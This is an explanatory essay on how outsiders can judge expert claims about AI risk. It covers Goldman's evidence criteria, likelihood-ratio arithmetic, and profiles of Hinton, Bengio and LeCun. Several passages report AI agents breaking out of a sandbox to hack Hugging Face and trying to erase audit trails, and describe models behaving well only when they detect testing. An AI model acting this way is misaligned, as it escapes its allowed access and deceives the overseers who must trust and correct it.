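# Who gets believed about AI risk: credentials, insider status, money and community judgement

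## How an outsider can judge a claim about AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence does serious harm, from fraud and lost jobs to human extinction. The sharpest arguments concern two kinds of system that, by most accounts, nobody has built yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence would far exceed them in nearly every field. Scientists, company employees, investors and writers all make public claims about how near such systems are and how dangerous they would be. Some also state their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI leading to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

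Senior computer scientists disagree widely about AI risk. One may warn that AI could end human life within a few decades, while another, with as many publications and prizes, calls the idea nonsense. To settle the question on its merits, a reader would have to learn a lot about machine learning, examine models that companies have not released, and reason about events that have no precedent. Almost nobody can do all that, so most people judge the speakers instead.

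The problem of judging experts without being one is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its modern form in *Experts* (2001), where he asked whether a novice can have good reason to trust one of two rival experts more than the other without becoming an expert. Some philosophers hold that we may accept what people tell us unless we have reason to doubt it. Goldman points out that this default doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, since the listener cannot believe both. To choose between them, the listener needs evidence about the speakers themselves.

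### Authority, credibility and expertise

Epistemic authority is the standing that leads others to believe what a person says on a subject without checking it. Credibility is how far a particular claim by a person deserves belief, regardless of their standing. A scientist has the same authority from one interview to the next, but her credibility should change with the question. She may be highly credible on how a neural network learns, and much less so on how governments will behave in 2035.

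Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds a substantial body of true beliefs about a field, far more than most people do, and can apply them to new questions. A "reputational expert" is someone widely thought to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and the state of the debate but may be wrong about the main question. Two scientists who contradict each other about extinction can both be experts in this weaker sense, so pointing out that someone is an expert rarely settles an argument about AI.

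A person can have either authority or expertise without the other. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, treats expertise as an absolute threshold and authority as a relation between two people. A second-year computer science student may be an authority for her grandparents without being an expert, and a superb researcher whom nobody has heard of has expertise but no authority. Lange favours a definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger that also requires an authority to actually be better placed to know, which someone with standing in public debate may not be.

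### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Much of any expert's argument is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether the premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from how the experts handle objections. If one answers every objection and the other repeatedly leaves objections standing, that is some sign that the first knows more, even to a listener who cannot follow the details. The sign is easy to misread, because a well-coached speaker can look like a well-informed one. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom Goldman cites, warned that a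 speaker's manner is an especially poor guide wherever there is a lucrative market for it. That warning applies to podcasts and conference stages. A careful reader can still notice some flaws in an argument about AI risk without expertise, such as a change in the meaning of "AGI" halfway through.

Agreement is more persuasive when people reached their views separately. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Counting the followers adds nothing to the guru's word, just as a rumour is no more credible because four people have passed it on. A small group of people who reached their views separately can outweigh a large group who did not. Goldman says he would not advise a novice to switch sides if creationists came to outnumber evolutionary biologists.

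Credentials are a form of agreement, because an institution grants a degree when it is satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods, and knows or accepts the propositions, that its examiners consider fundamental. A credential is therefore about as reliable as the field that grants it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions had extensive credentials but very doubtful expertise. In AI, a doctorate or a prize is good evidence that its holder can build or analyse learning systems, but no comparable institution examines people on how machines cleverer than humans would affect society.

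Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* raises a more general doubt about expert judgement. It reviews empirical evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts suffer from much the same cognitive biases. This is a strong conclusion, and it covers most forecasts about AI, though not an engineer's account of how her team trained a model.

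Interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Knowing who funded a study is therefore useful, even though the gap need not mean that anybody lied and some of it may come from companies choosing to study their more promising drugs.

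Nearly everybody in AI has an interest of some kind. An employee with shares gains if investors believe that AI is powerful and manageable. A safety charity depends on donors who fear a catastrophe, and an academic sceptic may have spent a career on a rival approach. Evidence of bias therefore helps an outsider choose between two speakers only when one is clearly more compromised than the other. A bias that runs through a whole research community is harder to spot. Members may habitually oversell their findings to outsiders to win funding, and if they do, asking a second member doesn't help.

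The remaining source of evidence is an expert's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best. He points out that a novice who can't check an expert's claim when it is made may be able to check it later. Only specialists can assess the statement "There will be an eclipse of the sun on April 22, 2130 ..." today, but anyone there on that day will be able to check it. Someone who keeps getting such statements right probably has knowledge that the rest of us lack, especially if there were many possible answers and a lucky guess was unlikely. Once a few people have proved themselves in this way, their students and the colleagues they vouch for gain some credibility too.

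Checking a forecaster's track record is harder for AI risk because nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time to use the score. A reader has to look at the same person's nearer forecasts, such as what AI systems would be able to do by a certain year, and assume that skill at those carries over to forecasting extinction, which it may not.

Using this list well can take expertise. A novice may not be able to tell whether a rebuttal met the objection or whether a successful forecast was hard to make, so readers should be modest about fine distinctions between speakers. Expertise matters less for coarser checks, such as noticing that a witness wasn't present for the events they describe or that six sources are all quoting a seventh.

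### How much one statement should move a reader

The five kinds of evidence feed into a single calculation. Goldman uses it to analyse agreement between experts, and it works just as well for one speaker. It treats the fact that somebody said something as a piece of evidence, to weigh like any other:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(statement if the claim is true) / P(statement if the claim is false)

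"Prior" means before hearing the statement and "posterior" means after. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false.

A witness's assertion is strong evidence only if she would have been much less likely to make it were the claim false. Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a witness then asserts it. The reader thinks she would have done so with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A different witness, who warns about everything, would have asserted the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. He may be sincere and even right, but his assertion is very weak evidence: its likelihood ratio is 1.125, so it alone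 would raise the probability from 10% to about 11%.

Further witnesses multiply the odds again, but only by whatever each one adds to what the reader has already heard:

| Who speaks | Probability of speaking if true | Probability of speaking if false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A selective witness | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 10% → 25% |
| A man who warns about everything | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 10% → 11% |
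| After the selective witness, an independent one like her | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 25% → 50% |
| After the selective witness, a colleague who usually follows her but sometimes checks | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 25% → 31% |
| After the selective witness, a follower who repeats whatever she says | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% → 25% |

The last row is the case of Goldman's guru, but Goldman's proof also applies to followers who don't accept everything the guru says. Suppose the second person agrees with the first only 40% of the time. If that rate is the same whether the first person is right or wrong, the second person's agreement is still no evidence that the first is right. Independence here means that the second person is less likely to agree when the first is wrong. That can be because he made his own observation or ran his own experiment, or because he listened to her reasons, looked for flaws in them and found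 none.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should treat experts as independent until we learn otherwise. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field so often take their views from the same third party. His point applies equally to open letters about AI with hundreds of signatures and to dismissals of AI risk. If ten engineers have all picked up the same one-line argument against AI risk and never tested it, their agreement is about as much evidence as one engineer's opinion.

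The same arithmetic applies to silence. The selective witness stays silent with probability 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, so her silence halves the odds and lowers the reader's estimate from 10% to about 5%. For the man who warns about everything, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, so his silence also halves the odds and is as informative as hers, even though his warnings are nearly worthless. Silence means much less from a former employee bound by a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company, because such a person might well keep quiet whether or not the claim is true.

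The numbers are mostly guesses, and nobody should take the second digit seriously. The calculation is useful because it makes the reader ask whether this person would have said the same thing if it were false, a question that is easy to skip. It also shows how two sensible people can hear the same testimony and still disagree widely. Someone who began at 1% rather than 10% and heard the selective witness would end up at about 3%. If two equally good witnesses testify in opposite directions, with ratios of 3 and one third, the reader returns to her original estimate.

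In disputes about AI risk, a layperson who faces two rival authorities and doesn't know which to defer to will find it hard to avoid weighing their word alongside other evidence. Some argue that an authority's verdict should replace a layperson's own reasons, because if the authority is reliably better, mixing in the layperson's opinion will only make the result worse. That argument applies only once the layperson knows whom to defer to. Lange, writing about deference to AI systems, also rejects replacement, in favour of adding the authority's word to the other evidence.

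### Costly signals and statements against interest

A costly signal is an act that would be a large sacrifice for someone who did not believe what they say. A statement against interest is a claim that harms the speaker's own position if people believe it. Goldman uses neither term, but both follow from the formula, since each makes it less likely that the person would have made the claim insincerely.

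Suppose an engineer would come to believe that a certain system is dangerous with probability 0.6 if it is dangerous and 0.2 if it is not. People in her circle risk little by warning the public, and warnings bring attention. She would warn with probability 0.9 if she believed in the danger and 0.6 if she didn't. The probability that she warns is therefore 0.78 if the system is dangerous and 0.66 if it is not. The ratio is about 1.2, so her warning would raise a reader's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to about 12%.

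Now suppose that to give the warning she must resign and forfeit her unvested shares, which are not yet her own. If she believes the warning, the probability that she gives it is now only 0.3. If she doesn't believe it, she hardly ever gives it, say with probability 0.01. The ratio rises to 30, and the reader's estimate rises to about 23%.

In this model, however, no sacrifice can raise the reader's estimate above 25%. That is the estimate when the sacrifice is so large that only a believer would make it, which gives a ratio of 0.6 over 0.2. The limit exists because a sacrifice is evidence that she believes in the danger, but her belief is only as good as her judgement, and people have given up fortunes for things that were false. A sacrifice is also smaller than it seems if the person was about to leave anyway, or can expect a book contract and a warm welcome elsewhere.

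Statements against interest work the same way. In the cancer-drug studies, an unfavourable conclusion was rare when a company was paying, so one that did appear would deserve more attention than the same conclusion in a study funded by a nonprofit, other things being equal. The reader needs to be sure that the statement does go against the speaker's interest. An executive who calls his company's product dangerous may be inviting regulators to restrict it, or telling investors how powerful it is, and the two interpretations give very different ratios.

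### How close the speaker is to the work

Insiders, people who work or have worked at the companies that build the most capable models, draw much of their authority from having been close to the work. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) drew a distinction that helps in judging how much that closeness is worth. They based it on their own experience of studying physicists. A sociologist arrives in a field with no expertise. After long enough she may have "interactional expertise", which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the scientists and analyse what they do. She only rarely reaches "contributory expertise", which is enough to add to the science itself.

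A person can have contributory expertise without a certificate. After radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England, government scientists had to decide how farmers should manage their sheep. The farmers knew how sheep graze on those hills and how rainwater runs off them, and they had lived for decades beside a nuclear plant. According to Collins and Evans, who rely on a study by Brian Wynne, the farmers' knowledge was in some respects better than the scientists', and the scientists were reluctant to listen. The farmers had also learned, from long dealings with the plant's managers, to doubt what the managers announced. A former employee of an AI company may have learned in the same way which of the company's statements to discount.

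The distinction also limits how much weight credentials deserve. Collins and Evans argue that scientists have no more to offer than any other citizen on technical questions outside their own specialism. AI risk covers several specialisms, including machine learning, computer security, biology, economics and politics. Someone who contributes to one of them may be able to discuss a second but not contribute to it, and be a complete beginner in a third. A journalist or philosopher with good interactional expertise can report a technical dispute accurately and notice when a speaker misdescribes it, but cannot settle it.

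Contributory expertise does not make a person right either. Martin Fleischmann co-founded the study of cold fusion and knew far more about it than the members of the public who concluded, correctly as far as anyone can tell, that it had failed. They relied on the consensus among mainstream scientists. Outsiders cannot do the same for AI risk, because specialists still openly disagree.

People further from a technical question tend to be more certain about it. Collins and Evans describe how specialists keep running into one another's objections, while other scientists learn of the matter from summaries that leave out the doubts. Donald MacKenzie (1998), who had studied nuclear missile guidance, argued in *The Certainty Trough* that uncertainty about a technology falls and then rises with distance from it. The people who make the technology are rather unsure of it because they know where its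 accuracy figures come from. Those one step removed, who use it or have committed their institution to it, are the most confident. Uncertainty is higher again among outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise or back a competitor, such as the supporters of bomber aircraft who doubted missiles.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) apply the certainty trough to AI. They expect those closest to the technology to be less certain than those one stage removed, and they conclude that readers should be sceptical of assessors with political or financial stakes. These are separate reasons for caution, since a person can be both close to the work and heavily invested in it, as insiders at AI companies commonly are. The trough also assumes that makers judge their own product well. People do become attached to what they build, and critics who study climate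 modelling have questioned that assumption.

With those reservations, the trough is a reason not to read hesitation as ignorance. An engineer who says she doesn't know whether the next model will be safe may be better informed than a salesman who is sure it will be or an AI safety enthusiast who is sure it won't. But the trough describes groups, so a particular confident person may still have good reason to be confident. Surveys of AI researchers can test the trough only in part.

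### Four kinds of assertion

People who comment on AI usually make more than one kind of claim. A former employee might say in a single interview that her company released a model without finishing its safety tests, that most of her old colleagues expect AGI by 2030, that AGI will arrive by then and will probably go badly, and that governments should therefore halt the work. The first claim is an observation, the second a report of what other people believe, the third a forecast and the fourth a judgement about what should be done. Listeners tend to believe or disbelieve all four together, but a reader would have to check each one differently.

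The claim about the unfinished tests is first-hand testimony, a report of what the speaker saw or heard. Goldman compares such cases to a juror listening to an eyewitness. The juror can ask whether the witness was present and could see. An outsider can likewise ask whether the speaker worked on that model at that time, whether she saw the test records or only heard about them from someone else, and whether documents or a second witness support her account. Prizes and seniority hardly matter, so a junior tester who ran the tests is a better source than a famous scientist who did not.

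Her report about her colleagues is also an observation, but of their opinions. People talk most to those who think as they do, so "most of my colleagues" may mean only the ones she talks to often. A survey of the staff would be a better check than her memory. Even if she is right about what her colleagues believe, whether their agreement is evidence about 2030 depends on how many of them worked it out for themselves.

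To check an AI company insider's forecast of when AGI will arrive, a reader first needs to know what she means by AGI, since definitions vary enough to shift the date by years. The forecast also needs a date and a probability, or nobody can tell later whether it failed. After that, the best evidence is how her earlier forecasts turned out. Having worked inside the company probably helps her predict the next year or so, because she has seen what is being developed. It is less clear that it helps with events a decade away, which depend on discoveries nobody has made and on the decisions of people she has never met.

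The call for a halt rests on values as well as on the forecast. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% can disagree completely about what to do, because one of them cares more about the diseases that AI might cure, or trusts governments less. Collins and Evans separate the technical side of a public decision from the political side, where scientists have the same rights as other citizens. The former employee's years at the company give her no special standing on how much risk is worth taking for how much benefit. A reader can ask her which forecast her proposal depends on, and whether she would still make it if the probability were half as large.

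## Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun: what scientific standing certifies

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Journalists call them the "godfathers of AI". A deep-learning system is a large network of simple units, loosely inspired by brain cells, that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between the units. Today's chatbots all learn this way.

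Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun calls that science fiction. All three hold the same prize for the same work, so the prize can't help a reader choose between them. The two-to-one split is also weak evidence, because three people are a tiny sample and these three have influenced one another for decades. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s and later alongside Bengio at Bell Labs.

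### How Hinton's authority grew

Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, saying he wanted to speak more freely about the potential harms of AI (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). His resignation was fairly weak evidence of his sincerity, because a famous man of 75 gives up much less by resigning than a young engineer with unvested shares. But it removed one reason to doubt him, since he no longer had an employer to protect.

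In October 2024 Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work on neural networks. Fortune (2024) called him "a walking paradox" because the discovery that made him famous had become his great worry. The prize made him far more quotable, but the committee was judging decades-old research and had no reason to examine his views on extinction. Hinton himself has joked about how oddly the prize fits him, telling a New York audience that he had put the odds of "a theoretical psychologist hiding in computer science" winning it at about one in two million (Fortune, 2026). In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he says he had dreamt of winning for working out how the brain works, "but I didn't figure out how the brain works".

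By September 2026 Hinton was briefing members of Congress on the dangers of AI, at a private, bipartisan meeting at the Capitol that Senator Bernie Sanders had called. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed three speakers: Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had investigated an incident in which AI agents (programs that act on their own) belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026).

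That headline was typical. In Greece, Fourlis's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) also led with the "godfather". Cotra was the better source on the break-in, because she had looked into it and Hinton, as far as anyone has reported, had not. Hinton knows that his reputation attracts coverage and uses it deliberately. He told documentary makers that it makes him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use it to the full, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*.

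Hinton's main argument is that humans control the planet because they are cleverer than other animals, though many animals are stronger. According to the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), he expects AI to become cleverer than humans within three to ten years, and thinks people may lose control once such systems write their own code and improve themselves. He told reporters after the Capitol briefing that AI was already designing better AI. He doesn't think disaster is inevitable. He wants strict rules and research into systems that have no wish to harm people, and he supports a proposal for compulsory testing and independent evaluation. Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026) reports that Finland's president and 32 other countries have backed the proposal.

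### Where the probabilities come from

All three men have put numbers on the danger at one time or another, though not on the same event:

| Who and when | Probability | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, June 2024 | above 50% | AI catastrophe, on his own impression alone |
| Hinton, June 2024 | 10–20% | the same, after allowing for other people's views |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | human extinction within thirty years |
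| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | human extinction within ten years |
| Bengio, July 2023 | about 20% | a catastrophic outcome |
| LeCun, April 2024 | below 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity |

In June 2024, Hinton said that his own estimate of the risk was more than 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% because other well-informed people put the risk much lower. That is a reasonable way to treat colleagues who disagree. But it means the figure most people quote as Hinton's is partly based on other people's opinions, so a reader who averages it with a sceptic's number counts the sceptics twice.

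In 2026, a BBC interviewer asked Hinton whether there was a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, a figure from an Anthropic researcher. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that he answered that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% seemed not unreasonable. Taken literally, 10% in ten years is a risk of about 1% a year, compared with 0.4% to 0.7% a year for his earlier estimate of 10–20% over thirty years. He is probably more worried than he was, but he was agreeing to a number somebody else had chosen, just after saying that nobody knew how to estimate the risk.

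Hinton's dates also rely on other people's predictions. He told Congress, in support of his warning, that researchers' predictions for superintelligence had come down from thirty or fifty years to "only a few years". La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he had been listening to talks by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Hinton took Christiano to be saying that an AI takeover could come within eighteen months. He found this terrifying and said he would tell a group of government leaders about it that Friday.

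Christiano's own position was more conditional. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, and he gave roughly even odds of a takeover only if the laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. He is a serious source, and his alarm is a change of mind. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Hinton's endorsement adds some support, because he can follow the technical reasoning and might have rejected it. Still, an official who hears the warning from Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and later from Christiano has heard one forecast and an endorsement of it, rather than two independent forecasts.

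### Bengio: the drivers and the speed cameras

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News. He gave some of the reasoning behind his 2023 risk estimate of 20%, so readers who disagree can see which assumption they would change. He gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human-level abilities within a decade, and thought it more likely than not that such AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those two probabilities gives more than 25%, so he must have made some further allowance to arrive at 20%.

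By late 2026 Bengio was asking companies and governments to stop building ever more capable systems. His main argument in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* is about how companies train their models. He compares it to paying drivers to arrive early and then putting speed detectors along the motorway. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and the clever ones may tamper with them. He says AI models already act like the drivers who slow down only at the detectors, behaving well when they can tell that someone is testing them. He expects models to get better at hiding what they do as they become more capable. He wants to train systems that behave more like a driver who believes God is always watching. The comparison explains the problem well, but it is not evidence that anyone can build such a system.

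Bengio is trying to build it at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reports that the governments of Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million on 16 September 2026, a day after the interview in which he gave that warning. He can't sell shares in a nonprofit, but he still has a stake in being believed, because LawZero's funding depends on governments believing both that present methods are dangerous and that he may have a better one. Hinton has no comparable organisation, though Amar Ujala mentions a forthcoming book.

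### LeCun: the same opinion with different interests

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. One reason is that he doesn't think large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a viable path to human-like intelligence, as he said at Sciences Po in Paris (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence*, 2026). They learn mostly by predicting the next word in a text, which he thinks leaves them without a proper understanding of the physical world. He also expects progress to come gradually and in many fields at once. In Seoul, he argued that no all-powerful AI would suddenly appear and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026).

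Hinton compares the Hugging Face break-in to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, as a warning of something worse. LeCun says that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had put them in a badly designed sandbox, the sealed environment that should have kept them off the internet. Readers can judge LeCun's explanation on the evidence, without relying on either man's prizes. NDTV Profit reports that the agents tried to erase their audit trails to hide their actions from their supervisors, and it seems unlikely that anybody asked them to do that. LeCun may well be right that better engineering would have prevented the break-in, but he also says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which is a reason to expect more break-ins.

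LeCun's opinions hardly changed when he left Meta, the owner of Facebook, in late 2025, but his financial interests did. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, his doubts about language models were close to a statement against interest, because they were awkward for an employer trying to catch up with its rivals. Those doubts are now the sales pitch for AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. The company builds "world models", which learn from cameras and other sensors to predict the consequences of actions. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. AMI Labs could be worth many times that if language models stall, but there will be much less need for it if they reach human-level intelligence.

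LeCun also has a commercial reason to play down extinction risk. In El Destape's *Está delirando*, he worries more that large technology companies will influence regulation to protect themselves from new competitors, which include his own company, AMI Labs. He accuses people who work on AI safety of having "an agenda to push", by which he means Effective Altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in extinction risk. His own interests deserve the same scrutiny. They don't show that he is insincere, since he already put the risk below 0.01% when he worked for Meta, but because of them his more recent statements add little to the older ones.

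LeCun's argument that language models are too limited to be dangerous doesn't apply to the systems he is trying to build. Observer quotes his hope that world models will lead to systems that can plan and reason, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". If he succeeds, those systems will be much closer to what Hinton fears, and LeCun's case for safety will rest entirely on gradual progress and good standards.

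### What 350 signatures add

Hinton and Bengio both signed the best-known public statement about AI and extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun had not signed when it was published.

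The statement was short on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that a long list of proposals "dilutes the message". He wanted people who disagreed about the details to be able to sign together. Two months before the statement, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had organised a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. It drew more than 1,000 signatures, but few from the leading laboratories.

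That made the statement easier to sign but less informative about the size of the danger. It contains no date or probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign next to someone who puts it at 60%. The signatures are very good evidence of what researchers think, and they showed that the worry was no longer confined to a few eccentrics, which was Hendrycks's point. He said that many people in AI had expressed such concerns only in private.

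The list of signatures on the Center for AI Safety's statement is weaker evidence that the researchers are right than it would be if everyone had signed independently. The Center first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the major laboratories, where some employees signed. Some of them had surely thought about the subject for years, but others may have signed because Hinton had. Suppose a reader gives the statement a 10% chance of being right, and the first signature has a likelihood ratio of 3. Four more equally informative, independent signatures would bring the reader to 96%. If each of the four has a ratio of only 1.1, because those signers mostly trusted the first, the reader ends up at 33%. Outsiders can't tell where the real list falls between those cases. An open letter also doesn't show how many people read it and declined to sign,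 which a survey can at least try to measure.

### Does building the technology help in predicting its effects?

The best reason to listen to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun is that they understand how the technology works. They know from experience that nobody writes a trained network's rules by hand, so its makers can't tell from the program what it will do in a new situation. Many confident predictions about AI, both hopeful and gloomy, overlook this. The three also made one very impressive forecast by continuing to work on neural networks through years when most of their field thought the approach was finished. Plenty of scientists back unpopular ideas and we mostly hear about the ones who turn out to be right, but the forecast still counts for something. Unfortunately, it counts equally for all three, so it doesn't help us decide whom to believe when they disagree about AI risk.

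The motives of Hinton and Bengio, the two who warn, give some reason to think they are sincere, though not that they forecast well. Neither needed the attention, and their warnings make their life's work look worse. Hinton now says that humanity might have been better off if nobody had developed AI, and Bengio says that he should have seen the most serious risks earlier. People don't usually say such things about their own careers unless they mean them.

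Forecasting the effects of a technology is a different skill from inventing it. The effects depend on what customers, employers and governments do, and a laboratory is not a particularly good place to learn about that. Even the technology itself has surprised its inventors. Bengio says that progress towards intelligent machines has gone "beyond our expectations".

Hinton's best-known failed prediction was about radiology. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, because it was obvious that deep learning would do the job better within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed, but hospitals still train radiologists and in many places can't find enough of them. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had been thinking only of reading images,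 and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton has a point about the images, since software now matches specialists at some narrow reading tasks. But his advice was about a profession, and radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. Hospitals buy new systems slowly, and the number of scans keeps growing. Hinton understood the networks well but didn't know nearly enough about hospitals. If medical schools had followed his advice, patients would be worse off today. His predictions about AI risk also combine claims about networks with claims about institutions, and a reader has more reason to trust him on what networks may learn to do than on how a bank, an army or a parliament will respond.

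One missed forecast is too little to judge his record by, but his newer forecasts will give readers more evidence. Alleyne (2025), in *A Stark Warning*, reports his December 2025 prediction that millions of jobs could disappear by 2026, which is hard to score because "could" allows for almost any outcome. A forecast he gave The Guardian in autumn 2026 is much easier to score. He expects a "Chernobyl" of AI in 2026 or 2027, such as an attack that causes serious power cuts or paralyses the financial system for a week, and by the end of 2027 anybody will be able to say whether it happened.

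LeCun has also made a prediction that failed. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because he thought no text explained anything so obvious. Within about a year chatbots were answering such questions correctly. 박 reports that by October 2026 LeCun was saying that AI merely reproduces accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software development. Those are large exceptions, and an agent needs software skill to break into a website. Like Hinton, who was too quick to predict the end of a profession, LeCun was too quick to say what a method could never do, and both were speaking about the technology that had made them famous.

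### Mitchell's and Gebru's objections

Some computer scientists object to the attention these men receive. Timnit Gebru studies the harm that existing AI systems do, and left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, summarises her position from a journalist's June 2023 report. She regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies, and doubts the credibility of anyone who switches from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers.

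The charge about investment fits company executives better than it fits two professors, although Hinton's and Bengio's names lent weight to a statement that executives also signed. Changing sides isn't a bad sign in itself, because a warning from someone who praised AI for forty years is more informative than one from someone who always feared it. Gebru's own history makes a stronger case against how the public decides whom to believe. She left Google more than two years before Hinton did and lost more by it, but far fewer people heard her. When CNN asked Hinton about critics like her in May 2023, he replied that their concerns were less "existentially serious" than machines taking over. That may be true if a takeover is likely enough, but its likelihood was the question in dispute.

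Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to both the claim and its prominence. She told El País in 2024 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", and that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The usual reply is that a system can understand a value without acting on it, as Bengio's drivers know the speed limit and still break it. His example shows that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though it doesn't prove that a superintelligent system would behave like those drivers.

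Mitchell also said that concentrating on extinction takes attention away from things that matter now. Swoboda and colleagues examine this argument in detail and find its evidence weak. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk. Swoboda and colleagues add that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. Hinton also warns about mass unemployment and a widening gap between rich and poor. Even if talk of extinction distracts people, that is a reason to discuss it less and doesn't show whether the danger is real. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause, so he has an interest in the answer, but the reasoning is simple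 enough for readers to check without relying on him.

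## Surveys of AI researchers: what a count of experts shows

Survey organisers know how many people they asked, unlike the organisers of an open letter. This is one reason "most experts think" can carry more weight than one scientist's word. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* is a typical headline. The article contrasts the average expert with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

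The average expert's view is a survey result that depends on whom researchers ask, how they word the question, who replies and how they combine the answers. Some of these factors can shift a forecast by decades.

### The AI Impacts series

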